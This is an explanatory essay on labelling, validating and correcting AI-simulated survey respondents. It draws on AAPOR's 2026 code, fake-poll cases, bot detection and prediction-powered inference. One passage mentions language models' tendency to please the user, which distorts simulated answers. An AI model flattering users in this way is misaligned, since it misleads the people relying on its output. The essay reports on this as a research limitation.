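In March 2026, the nonprofit Heartland Forward published results on maternal health produced by Aaru, a company that simulates people with AI. The *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports that 88% of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious problem and 78.8% support more federal funding to reduce it. Only its last section, headed "About Aaru & this poll", explains that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals".

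The results also include personal experiences. Nearly 60% of "respondents" report that they or someone close to them had complications during pregnancy or childbirth, rising to 67.7% in rural areas. Because the respondents are simulated, these figures only estimate how often real people would report complications. GPT-5.2 did badly on a question about people's own medical care in Verasight's tests. Aaru's own system may do better, but the document gives no error figure, though it calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate" and free of factors such as bias.

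The accompanying press release, Heartland Forward's *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health*, does mention a "simulation-based polling methodology". But the same sentence describes this as "surveying general-population adults", with "targeted oversamples" in nine Southern states. Pollsters oversample a group by interviewing extra members of it, so a reader who knows the term will probably conclude that Aaru interviewed a lot of Southerners.

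Axios reported the results as the views of American adults. It later updated the article "to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm", according to an editor's note quoted by Tangermann in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*. Readers still have to infer from this wording that nobody was interviewed.

Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation, and professional journalists still missed it. One case can't show how often readers overlook such disclosures, but it is a good reason to put the flag in the title and next to the figures, where readers who skip the methodology will still see it.

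### What the 2026 code requires

AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June 2026 to define participants and respondents as human beings. The code lists "silicon responses, digital twins, synthetic responses" as examples of data that do not count as participants, and requires researchers to identify any such data in a study of public opinion.

The code also restricts the words "poll" and "survey". Researchers should not use them for AI-generated data because they imply that the data come mainly from human respondents. Under this rule, "Maternal Health Poll" would need a new title, such as "Simulated estimates of opinion on maternal health".

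AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* lists the twelve things a researcher must disclose when releasing results. The table shows the ones that matter most for a simulation.

| Subject | What the researcher must disclose |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Who paid for the research and who conducted it |
| Instruments | Exact question wording, and any instructions given to chatbots |
| Source of the sample | Whether it was random, opt-in, AI-generated or a mixture |
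| AI-generated responses | How they were generated |
| Number of interviews | The number of human responses from each source |
| Data quality | Checks for bots and fabricated profiles, and any answers filled in or replaced |
| Limitations | Unmeasured error, including the limitations of AI tools |
| Use of AI | What AI did, and how researchers checked its output |

The number of human responses is probably the most useful item on a label for an ordinary reader, because "based on 5,000 simulated respondents" sounds like a large poll and "human responses: 0" is hard to misunderstand.

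It is important to describe how the responses were generated. Tangermann cites the psychologist Jamie Cummins, who found that a few decisions can dramatically change how closely a simulated sample matches human data. The temperature setting is one such decision.

The code calls for researchers to name the software they used to sort written answers into categories, but it doesn't explicitly require the name and version of a model that generated the answers. It requires a description of how researchers validated the output, but no error figure, and they may state that the information is unavailable. A company could therefore follow the whole code without telling readers whether its results are usually off by 2 points or 20.

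The placement of the disclosures also matters. The code calls for "reasonable effort" to spare readers from following several links to find them, but this still allows a note on the last page. Although AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow the code, AAPOR can't compel a technology company that has never joined.

### Mixed samples

The rules are less clear when a study combines human and simulated respondents. If 900 of 1,000 respondents are human, people are the main source of data, so the code may allow the word "survey". The description must still make clear that not all the participants were human.

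FiftyPlusOne is stricter and refuses to use any result that includes AI-generated respondents, even if most respondents were human. It stated this policy in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), published after the maternal health release.

FiftyPlusOne first argues that a poll measures opinion by asking people, whereas a simulation only predicts it, though it accepts that the predictions can be useful and sometimes close to the truth. Its second argument is statistical. Averaging polls works because the pollsters' errors partly cancel out, but simulations tend to share errors, sometimes because they draw on the same earlier polls. The averaging model also can't estimate how much new information a simulation contains.

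Suppose support for a policy is 50% and three polls find 47%, 51% and 52%. Their average is exactly right. Adding three simulations that all give 60% raises the average to 55%, and the agreement among the simulations makes that wrong figure look more certain.

The second argument is strongest when results are unlabelled, because an aggregator that knew which results were simulated could leave them out, list them separately or give them less weight. The argument against calling simulated results polls would remain however accurate they became.

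### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act has a broader disclosure rule that was not written for surveys. Under Article 50, as adopted in 2024, anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

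A simulated survey could easily fall into this exception. A think tank might generate 2,000 answers, reduce them to a few percentages and have its staff write the report. Humans would then have written, or at least reviewed, the published text, even though no human had supplied the opinions.

Article 50 also requires developers to make their systems mark generated text so that software can detect it. The mark may help identify a generated essay, but it disappears once a program counts the answers and reports "56% support". The more specific rules in AAPOR's code are probably more useful for simulated opinion.

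### A label for a simulated study

The following label is for an invented study in which a company used personas to estimate whether American adults think AI developers should need a government licence. The simulation gave 56% in favour, 29% against and 15% unsure.

| | |
|---|---|
| Type of result | Simulated estimate, not a poll or survey |
| People who answered this question | 0 |
| Simulated respondents | 2,000, generated on 5 October 2026 |
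| Conducted and paid for by | Example Research, for a company that develops AI |
| Source of the personas | Census data from 2024; party and chatbot use from a survey of 5,000 adults in February 2026 |
| Model | Example Model 4.1, temperature 1, training cut-off March 2026, no later news supplied |
| Question and prompt | Full wording printed below the results |
| Accuracy check | 20 other questions about AI, answered by 1,500 people in September 2026 and unpublished when the simulation ran |
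| Mean absolute error in that check | 7 points on average, 19 on the worst question |
| Error for comparison | 13 points from guessing equal shares; about 1 point from chance in a real poll of 1,500 |
| Least accurate group | Adults under 30, with an average error of 14 points |
| Do not conclude | That a majority supports licences, that opinion has changed since March 2026, or that any particular person holds these views |

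The first two rows should appear wherever the result does. The rest can go directly below the result or on a linked page. This label would go further than AAPOR's code, which doesn't explicitly require the model's version, its training cut-off or an error figure.

The warning about a majority is needed because an error of ordinary size could make a minority look like a majority. An average error of 7 points across three options means that the gaps between the simulated and real shares add up to 21 points. If the simulation overstated support and understated the other two answers, real support would be 10.5 points lower than the simulated 56%, at 45.5%.

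The label dates the persona data and the model's training separately from the study because both may miss recent events. If a major AI accident had happened in July 2026, after both dates, a label that said only "October 2026" would wrongly suggest that the results reflected it. The label also names the sponsor, since a company that develops AI may benefit from a particular answer. It gives the exact model version so that others can repeat the study, which is difficult with only a brand name that covers several models.

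A persona of a named expert needs a different label. Above all, the label should state that the answer is in the model's words and is not a quotation from the expert. It should also list which of the expert's works the model received, give the date of the latest one, and state whether the expert approved the answer.

### Keeping the flag attached

People rarely share a whole report. They copy a chart, a sentence or a row of figures, and leave behind a note elsewhere that says the answers are simulated. Radcliffe advises social media accounts that republish polls to share only verified results and to link to the source instead of posting a screenshot, according to a summary by the polling podcast Strength In Numbers (2026).

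Publishers can't control what others crop, so the flag needs to be part of whatever readers might copy. In a chart, "Simulated by AI, no people interviewed" belongs in the title or inside the plot. In a sentence, the verb can show that the figure is simulated. "The model estimated that 56% of adults support licences" stays accurate when quoted alone, unlike "56% of adults support licences".

Written answers need even more care. If a report attributes the reply "I've driven a truck for twenty years and I'm scared of what's coming" to "Male, 52, Ohio", readers will picture a real driver, even if the introduction mentions simulation. The attribution should be "AI-generated reply for a persona: male, 52, Ohio". A general disclaimer is too easily separated from the words it covers, like Grammarly's disclaimer about the advice it attributed to experts.

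The fake Wedgewood polls spread into AI answers about elections. In *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, Innovating for the Public Good (2026) monitored how seven AI and search services answered voters' questions about 63 races. Between 24 July and 20 October, 869 of about 152,000 answers quoted a Wedgewood poll. Those answers were only 0.6% of the total, but they covered 15 races.

None of the collected answers cited Wedgewood's own website. Most cited aggregators' tables, including 481 that cited 270toWin and 97 that cited FiftyPlusOne. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented Wedgewood's poll as the latest, and 23 gave its sample size. None of the answers the group reviewed questioned the pollster.

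It wasn't an error for the chatbots to ignore Wedgewood's confession, because the data end on the day it came out. The polls also had no warning label for the chatbots to repeat. But a simulated result could reach chatbots the same way, and a table with columns for date, sample size and percentages has no obvious place for a flag. If an aggregator listed the invented licence study, "2,000" in the sample column would mislead both people and chatbots, so the entry should be "0 people (AI simulation)".

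### Flagging every record

A study that mixes people and simulated respondents needs to flag each row of its data as human or simulated. Suppose 600 people and 400 simulated respondents answer a question, with 50% of the people and 62% of the simulated respondents in favour. The combined result is 54.8%. An analyst can recover the 50% only if the flags show which rows to remove.

Treating the simulated rows as people would also make a less accurate result look more precise. The usual margin of error is about 3.1 points for 1,000 randomly chosen people and about 4.0 for 600. Later researchers might also use the combined file to train or test another simulation, and so partly compare one model's guesses with another's. FiftyPlusOne warns of such a loop, in which simulations are based on polls and polls on simulations until actual public opinion gets lost.

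*Mapping how LLMs debate societal issues when shadowing human personality traits* (Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella, 2026) shows that flagging every record is practical even for a large dataset. The researchers used 19 models to generate 190,000 statements on four subjects, including vaccines and the gender gap in science. The models wrote some statements as personas with 17 attributes and others as AI assistants. Each statement was saved in a dated file with the model's name and settings, the full prompt, any persona and the raw reply. The researchers also state that the collection is "not a surrogate for human opinions".

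Someone who finds a simulated statement on its own can trace it to a particular model and prompt if they have the whole file. A researcher who copies only the text into a spreadsheet loses this information, so they should also copy at least the word "simulated" and the model's name.

Researchers should also flag any real person's answer that they change. In August 2026, FiftyPlusOne permanently banned The Public Sentiment Institute, a pollster that had published an AI-generated "poll" in March. The later case involved real respondents to a poll of Florida's Republican primary for governor. The pollster thought it implausible that Jay Collins was polling in the twenties, so it selected Collins supporters whose "broader profile" seemed to fit other candidates' supporters and moved them toward James Fishback. The firm had not disclosed that Fishback's campaign paid it $1,575 in June.

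The firm replaced what people said with what their profiles suggested they ought to say. A simulation makes the same substitution, though there is no indication that the firm used AI. According to Strength In Numbers, Collins finished in the mid-20s and Fishback got 10%, so the original answers about Collins were close to the result. AAPOR's code requires researchers to disclose replaced data. A column marking each changed answer would also have let others undo the changes.

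### Why detection cannot replace disclosure

Honest labels matter partly because software can't tell from a published percentage whether the answers were simulated. "56% support" looks the same whether the answers came from people or a language model, or someone made the figure up.

Individual answers offer more clues. The Pew Research Center tested three ways of removing people who give false or careless answers to earn rewards, using data from 11,114 people who took an opt-in survey in November 2024 (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). Most of these respondents were probably human, but pollsters would use similar checks against AI.

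The first method used trap questions. Respondents failed if they claimed to have visited the International Space Station (10% did), used an invented social network called Fizzypress, or done either of two other things that almost certainly nobody had done. The second used a commercial service that tests people before the survey and checks their devices. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a record in a voter database.

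| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening service | Voter matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave an irrelevant, nonsensical or AI-like written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Lead for Kamala Harris over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

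The first two methods removed many bad answers, but they disagreed widely about how many respondents were bogus. Voter matching made matters worse, mainly because it removed honest people who didn't want to give their name and address. It also missed some bogus respondents, who supplied details that matched a real voter.

All three methods improved the data on individuals, but they also moved the estimated election result further from the true one, a Trump win of about two points. The bogus respondents had disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump, which had hidden the sample's lean toward Harris.

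Only about 1% of the written answers were "probable AI". Some contained phrases such as "As an AI", while others were far too formal for a survey. Mercer cautions that these were easy to spot and that subtler ones may have gone unnoticed. The reviewers who first sorted a sample of the answers had no category for AI and put such answers under "relevant". AI answers usually address the question, so a check for nonsense will tend to miss them.

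The survey is also two years old, and models have improved a great deal since then. Trap questions, such as whether the respondent has been to the space station, catch people who click "yes" without reading. A current model would read the question and answer "no", since hardly anyone has been there.

According to *How AI can rig polls* (2025), a press release about research at Dartmouth, AI-generated answers passed every quality check, and adding 10 to 52 of them to any of seven major national polls before the 2024 election would have reversed the predicted winner. So few were needed because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people where one candidate leads by 20 supporters, 21 false answers for the other candidate would reverse the lead. At five cents each, the price given in the release, they would cost about a dollar.

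A pollster who reports "human responses: 1,000" may be honest and still wrong, because some of the respondents may be bots. Polls that recruit people offline at random are generally immune to this problem, according to Mercer of Pew, which runs such a panel itself. The reasoning is sound, since a fraudster can't easily volunteer for a survey when the pollster chooses the participants. An opt-in survey should therefore describe its checks for bots next to the number of human responses, as AAPOR's code requires.

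Inspecting the raw data can sometimes expose a fabrication. Wedgewood's answers to written questions satisfied several aggregators in June. It gave FiftyPlusOne raw data on 15 October and confessed five days later, when FiftyPlusOne asked about the results of its investigation. AAPOR's code supports access to data but lets researchers withhold a dataset for up to a year after publishing their findings, which is too long a delay in an election campaign. McMorrow had left her race months before anyone outside Wedgewood could show that its polls were fake.

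## When can a simulation be used, and how can its error be bounded?

Readers can learn from a clear label that an answer came from a model, but not whether they should act on it. Researchers can limit the risk by using simulated answers only where a mistake would do little harm or where later work with real people will expose it. Otherwise, they need to interview some real people and use their answers to measure and correct the simulation's error.

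### Rehearsing a study

Defenders of simulation mostly recommend it for preparing research with people. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that models are already good enough for pilot studies, which look for problems before the main study. They also recommend simulation for exploratory work, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false leads. They hope simulations will replace some complete studies once researchers have dealt with problems such as stereotyped answers and models' tendency to please the user.

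Some of the best evidence that Anthis and colleagues cite comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments. On a measure of agreement between predicted and real effects, GPT-4 scored 91% and laypeople scored 84%. Experts did about as well as GPT-4 on the studies with expert forecasts. But Hewitt and colleagues did not report GPT-4's accuracy on the results that people found hard to predict, which Anthis and colleagues consider the most useful for discovery.

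*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes a simulated pilot for a survey on disaster preparedness. Seven methods predicted 16 answers for each of 189 people from their demographics. The pilot was meant to improve the questionnaire, for example by checking whether answers would vary and whether planned comparisons would include enough people. The researchers kept the simulated answers out of the final data.

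A simulated pilot is safer for finding ambiguous questions than for deciding which questions to drop. If a persona's reply shows that a question has two possible meanings, rewording it does little harm, even if no real person would have misread it. Dropping a question because all the simulated respondents agree is much riskier, since models often produce agreement where real people differ.

Simulated answers can also provide expectations to check. For example, the simulated Silicon Valley developers' answers were a poor substitute for a survey but a useful list of conventional beliefs that a survey might overturn. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this approach "simulate-then-validate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*.

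Simulation may be less useful for deciding which ideas deserve a real experiment. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published studies, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If a researcher had 100 ideas, of which 20 would work on people, a model with both of these rates would support about 16 of the good ideas and 66 of the bad ones. About 20% of the ideas it supported would be good, the same share as in the original list.

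### How many interviews does a simulation save?

For a researcher planning fieldwork, the number of interviews a simulation could save is more useful than its error in percentage points. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a simulation as worth 20 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a survey of 20 randomly chosen people. They asked 16 models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer. The models were worth 6 to 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys, and 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after their training. Most of the newer polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better.

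If a simulation is as accurate as a sample of 23 people, a researcher can average it with real answers by counting it as 23 extra respondents. On average, 20 interviews then become as accurate as 43, but 1,000 become only as accurate as 1,023. These figures are averages across questions, and the simulation can be far off on some of them. For the best model, a tenth of the questions caused half of the total squared error.

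Using more models hardly helped. All 16 together were as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

Including real answers from the same survey helped far more. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 by itself was about as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents, and this rose to 50 when its prompt included the results of half the other questions. The improvement was even larger for demographic and political groups, where the model's estimate went from matching a sample of 27 group members to matching one of 163 when the prompt included the result for the whole population. A pollster could therefore survey people for the national figure and use a model to estimate how groups differ from it. However, most of the new polls concerned politics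 around one American election, and the group results came mainly from one pollster.

Bang and colleagues also compared ways to allocate 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and averaging their answers with the simulation's was equivalent to surveying 81 respondents, compared with 72 for asking 100 people half the questions each and simulating the rest. When a pollster had asked the same question a few weeks before, that earlier result alone was equivalent to 286 respondents, so such questions need new interviews least.

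### Filling in missing answers

Long-running surveys have gaps because people skip questionnaires or drop out, and a persona built from someone's earlier answers might fill those gaps. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* using LISS, a Dutch panel that repeatedly surveys the same randomly selected households. For each of two tasks, they chose 500 people, built personas from answers given before 2023, and compared the personas' answers to later questions with the people's real answers.

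On the panel's regular questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers when given no personal information. The best persona, which used Gemini 3 Flash and retrieved relevant earlier answers, matched 53.6%. Nearly half of the answers filled in by even this persona would therefore be wrong, so they can't be used as records of what individuals think.

The personas improved the overall distribution of answers much more, reducing its distance from the real distribution from 0.53 to 0.30, where 0 means identical. But when Jia and colleagues sorted people into groups with similar answers, the personas' groups had almost nothing in common with the real ones. A company that used the personas to divide its customers into types would probably get the types wrong.

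Personas did best on questions with few answer options and little disagreement, especially those about family, politics and religion, and worst on questions about social life, leisure and personality. Jia and colleagues recommend checking personas against people whenever answers are likely to be varied, subjective or unusual. Personas add least on the easy questions, because filling in every missing answer with the most common one already works well there.

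### Checks before spending money on people

A researcher can reject some simulations before interviewing anyone. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) proposes three checks and tries them on male and female personas that rated how harmful various claims were.

- **Logical consistency:** the model's rating for an average person should fall between its ratings for men and women. If it gives men 3, women 4 and the average person 4.5, at least one rating must be wrong.
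- **Stability:** the same prompt should give similar ratings after a minor update to the model.
- **Agreement with well-founded expectations:** men and women should rate "A circle is round" as equally harmless, but differ on some claims about abortion.

None of the seven models and model versions passed every check. Only 20% of the 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic passed the consistency check. All three versions of GPT-3.5 produced a spurious gender difference on harmless claims such as the one about circles. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral showed no significant gender difference on abortion. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the checks are easy to repeat.

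Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement, because a model that gave every claim the same rating would pass the first two. A pass also applies only to the version tested. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers must establish validity separately for each way of generating answers and each use.

Whether a simulation is good enough also depends on what happens if it is wrong. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose criteria for political parties that want to simulate focus groups. A party must first decide what the group is for. A party that wants to see how voters form and defend their views in conversation needs real people, however low the stakes. If it only wants to compare messages, the requirements depend on the risk.

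| Risk | Example | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Making a rough shortlist of slogans | Personas written without voter data are acceptable |
| Limited, reversible decisions | Drafting answers to common questions | Personas based on voter data, preferably checked with people |
| Costly or far-reaching decisions | Paid advertising | A simulation adjusted using people's responses, plus a real test before launch |

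Novelli and colleagues give the example of a party that uses simulated swing voters to narrow down three campaign messages, then holds three focus groups with real swing voters before investing further. They based their criteria on published failures and principles of risk regulation, but have not tested whether parties that follow the criteria make better decisions.

They also warn of "results shopping", in which a faction runs simulations until one supports its position. Human focus groups carry the same risk, but each extra attempt takes weeks of work. A party could reduce the problem by committing in advance to a model, prompt and number of runs.

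### Correcting twins with a human sample

Even a very accurate model can produce misleading results if its errors follow a pattern. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, who used a model's labels in a statistical analysis. The labels were 90% accurate, but the intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 40% of the time. A good score on past questions therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on the error for a new one.

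*Prediction-powered inference* provides such a limit by having some people answer the same question as their twins. Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of adults support a rule requiring AI companies to report serious accidents. The pollster has digital twins of 2,000 randomly chosen people, and 62% of the twins support the rule. Another 200 people, chosen at random from the same population, answer the question themselves, and so do their twins. Support is 51% among these people and 60% among their twins.

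The second set of twins overstated support by 9 points. Applying the same correction to the first set gives

62 + (51 − 60) = 53%.

Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* why this works even with a biased model. Apart from chance differences, the model's average error is the same in both sets of twins, so it cancels out. If the twins' figures had been 92% and 90% instead of 62% and 60%, the corrected result would still be 53%.

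Removing the bias does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. The same calculation, written as 51 + (62 − 60), starts from the human result and adds 2 points. The larger set of twins was slightly more favourable than the twins of the 200 people, which suggests these 200 may include too few supporters by chance. If twins' answers poorly predict those of the people they model, this is weak evidence, and adding the full 2 points gives it too much weight.

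The pollster can instead multiply the adjustment by a weight *w*, giving 51 + *w*(62 − 60). Let *n* be the number of people interviewed, σ² the variance of their answers, and *r* the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. Assume that the twins' answers have the same variance, and that the first set of twins is so large that its average hardly varies by chance. The remaining uncertainty comes from the average of "person's answer minus *w* times twin's answer" across the *n* pairs. Its variance is

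(σ²/*n*) × (1 − 2*wr* + *w*²) = (σ²/*n*) × [(1 − *r*²) + (*w* − *r*)²].

The last term is a square, so its minimum is zero, reached when *w* = *r*. The best weight is therefore the correlation. The variance is then (1 − *r*²) times σ²/*n*, the variance of the human result alone, so the estimate is as precise as one from *n*/(1 − *r*²) people.

The twins in the Columbia studies had a correlation of about 0.2. Using 0.2 as the weight gives an estimate of 51 + 0.2 × 2 = 51.4%, which is as precise as interviewing 200/0.96, or about 208, people. The 2,000 twins therefore add the equivalent of about eight interviews. The full correction gives 53%, but its variance is 1.6 times that of the human result, so it is only as precise as interviewing 125 people, which is worse than using the 200 interviews alone.

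| Correlation between people and twins | Worth of 200 interviews, best weight | Worth of 200 interviews, full correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,000 |

The full correction helps only when the correlation is above 0.5. The bottom row also requires far more than 2,000 twins, because chance variation among the twins starts to matter at that level.

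The usual margin of error for 200 people is about 6.9 points. It falls to 6.8 with the best weight and rises to 8.8 with the full correction. These margins measure uncertainty about real opinion, unlike a margin calculated from the number of simulated respondents.

The pollster has to estimate the correlation from the 200 pairs, and the estimate will typically be off by about 0.07. This error does little harm here, since any weight between 0 and 0.4 is better than ignoring the twins. If the twins' answers vary less than people's, the best weight is higher than *r*, but the gain in precision is the same.

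### What the correction assumes and gains

The correction works only if the people interviewed are a random sample of the population, or if weighting makes them equivalent to one. If the 200 people took part because they like AI companies, their 51% is biased, and so is the corrected result. Wei and Zhu state that the method does not correct bias caused by people refusing to take part.

The two sets of twins must also represent the same population, and the pollster must build them from the same kind of information and run them on the same model with the same prompt. Otherwise their errors may not cancel. The model must not have learned from the 200 people's answers to the question, because it would then look more accurate for them than it is for everyone else. Finally, the human sample must be large enough. If only 12 of the 200 people are under 25, the method can't give a reliable correction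 for that age group.

The gains on real surveys have been modest. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions about health and opinions from two large American surveys, combined with census data on more than three million people. The best language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3% on average, so 200 interviews would provide about as much information as 206. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers increased it by about 7% to 12%.

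Language models are more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to learn from. On people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of about 0.44 with the real answers. A conventional model needed answers from roughly 1,000 people to do as well. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.44 would make 200 interviews worth about 248.

The simpler averaging method from Bang and colleagues can appear to save more interviews. Counting the twins' 62% as 23 extra respondents gives an estimate of 52.1%, which is as accurate as one from 223 interviews if the simulation performs as it did on past questions. But this method doesn't remove the simulation's bias on the current question. If the simulation is 30 points too high, it raises the estimate by about 3 points, and the margin of error doesn't reflect this.

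### Nobody was asked

Suppose a future model makes no errors, and a city council uses it to find out whether residents would accept AI cameras on buses. The council would learn the correct percentage without asking anyone. If it had asked residents, they could have objected to the wording, raised a problem the council had overlooked, or changed their minds after talking to others. They would also have known that they had given an answer, and could have protested if the council ignored it.

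*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which used data from a South Korean public deliberation on two nuclear reactors, states that "simulated participants are not people" and argues against letting them stand in for the public in policy decisions. This argument is based on the paper's results, so better models might weaken it. The objection about participation would remain, because a prediction of what people would say is not something they have said. A 2024 review by William Agnew and colleagues, quoted by Anthis and colleagues, made a related criticism, concluding that proposals to simulate participants "conflict with foundational values of work with human participants".

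Unlike a simulation, a random poll gives everyone some chance of taking part, and every answer comes from a person who may have to live with the decision. But polls also leave out nearly everyone. A poll of 1,000 American adults asks roughly one in 260,000 of them, and most people never get a chance to question the wording. That is a fair reason not to treat a poll as public consent.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI-generated votes matched people's choices more consistently for the group as a whole than for individuals. Accurate predictions wouldn't justify letting AI vote for people who stay at home. Even a perfect election forecast couldn't replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from the votes.

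Models are currently least accurate for many of the people whom surveys rarely reach, which weakens any argument that simulation gives these people a voice. Even the best model in Bang and colleagues' tests was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents on surveys of African and Latin American countries and on a third set of international questions. People who never hear about a simulation also can't correct what it attributes to them.

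The strongest reply to this objection is that many researchers don't claim to give anyone a say. A company choosing between two package designs has no duty to consult the public, and neither does a pollster checking whether a question is clear. The objection is weak in these cases, but strong when an institution says it has listened to people.

Replacing conversations with predictions may also change politics over time. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that leaders may take an AI's prediction of what the public thinks and repeat it to the public. People could then form their views partly in response to opinions that nobody had expressed. Polls can influence opinion too, but they are based on what some people said.

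Novelli and colleagues worry that political parties that rely on simulations for several campaigns will lose their skill at interpreting real conversations, such as telling polite agreement from enthusiasm. They concede that people have exaggerated similar fears about calculators and satellite navigation, and that a party with no tradition of such research may benefit from any evidence at all. But they argue that interpretive skill takes years of practice, so a party can't recover it quickly in a crisis.

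The bus council could avoid most of these problems by using simulated residents to find confusing questions, then asking real bus riders the improved questions.
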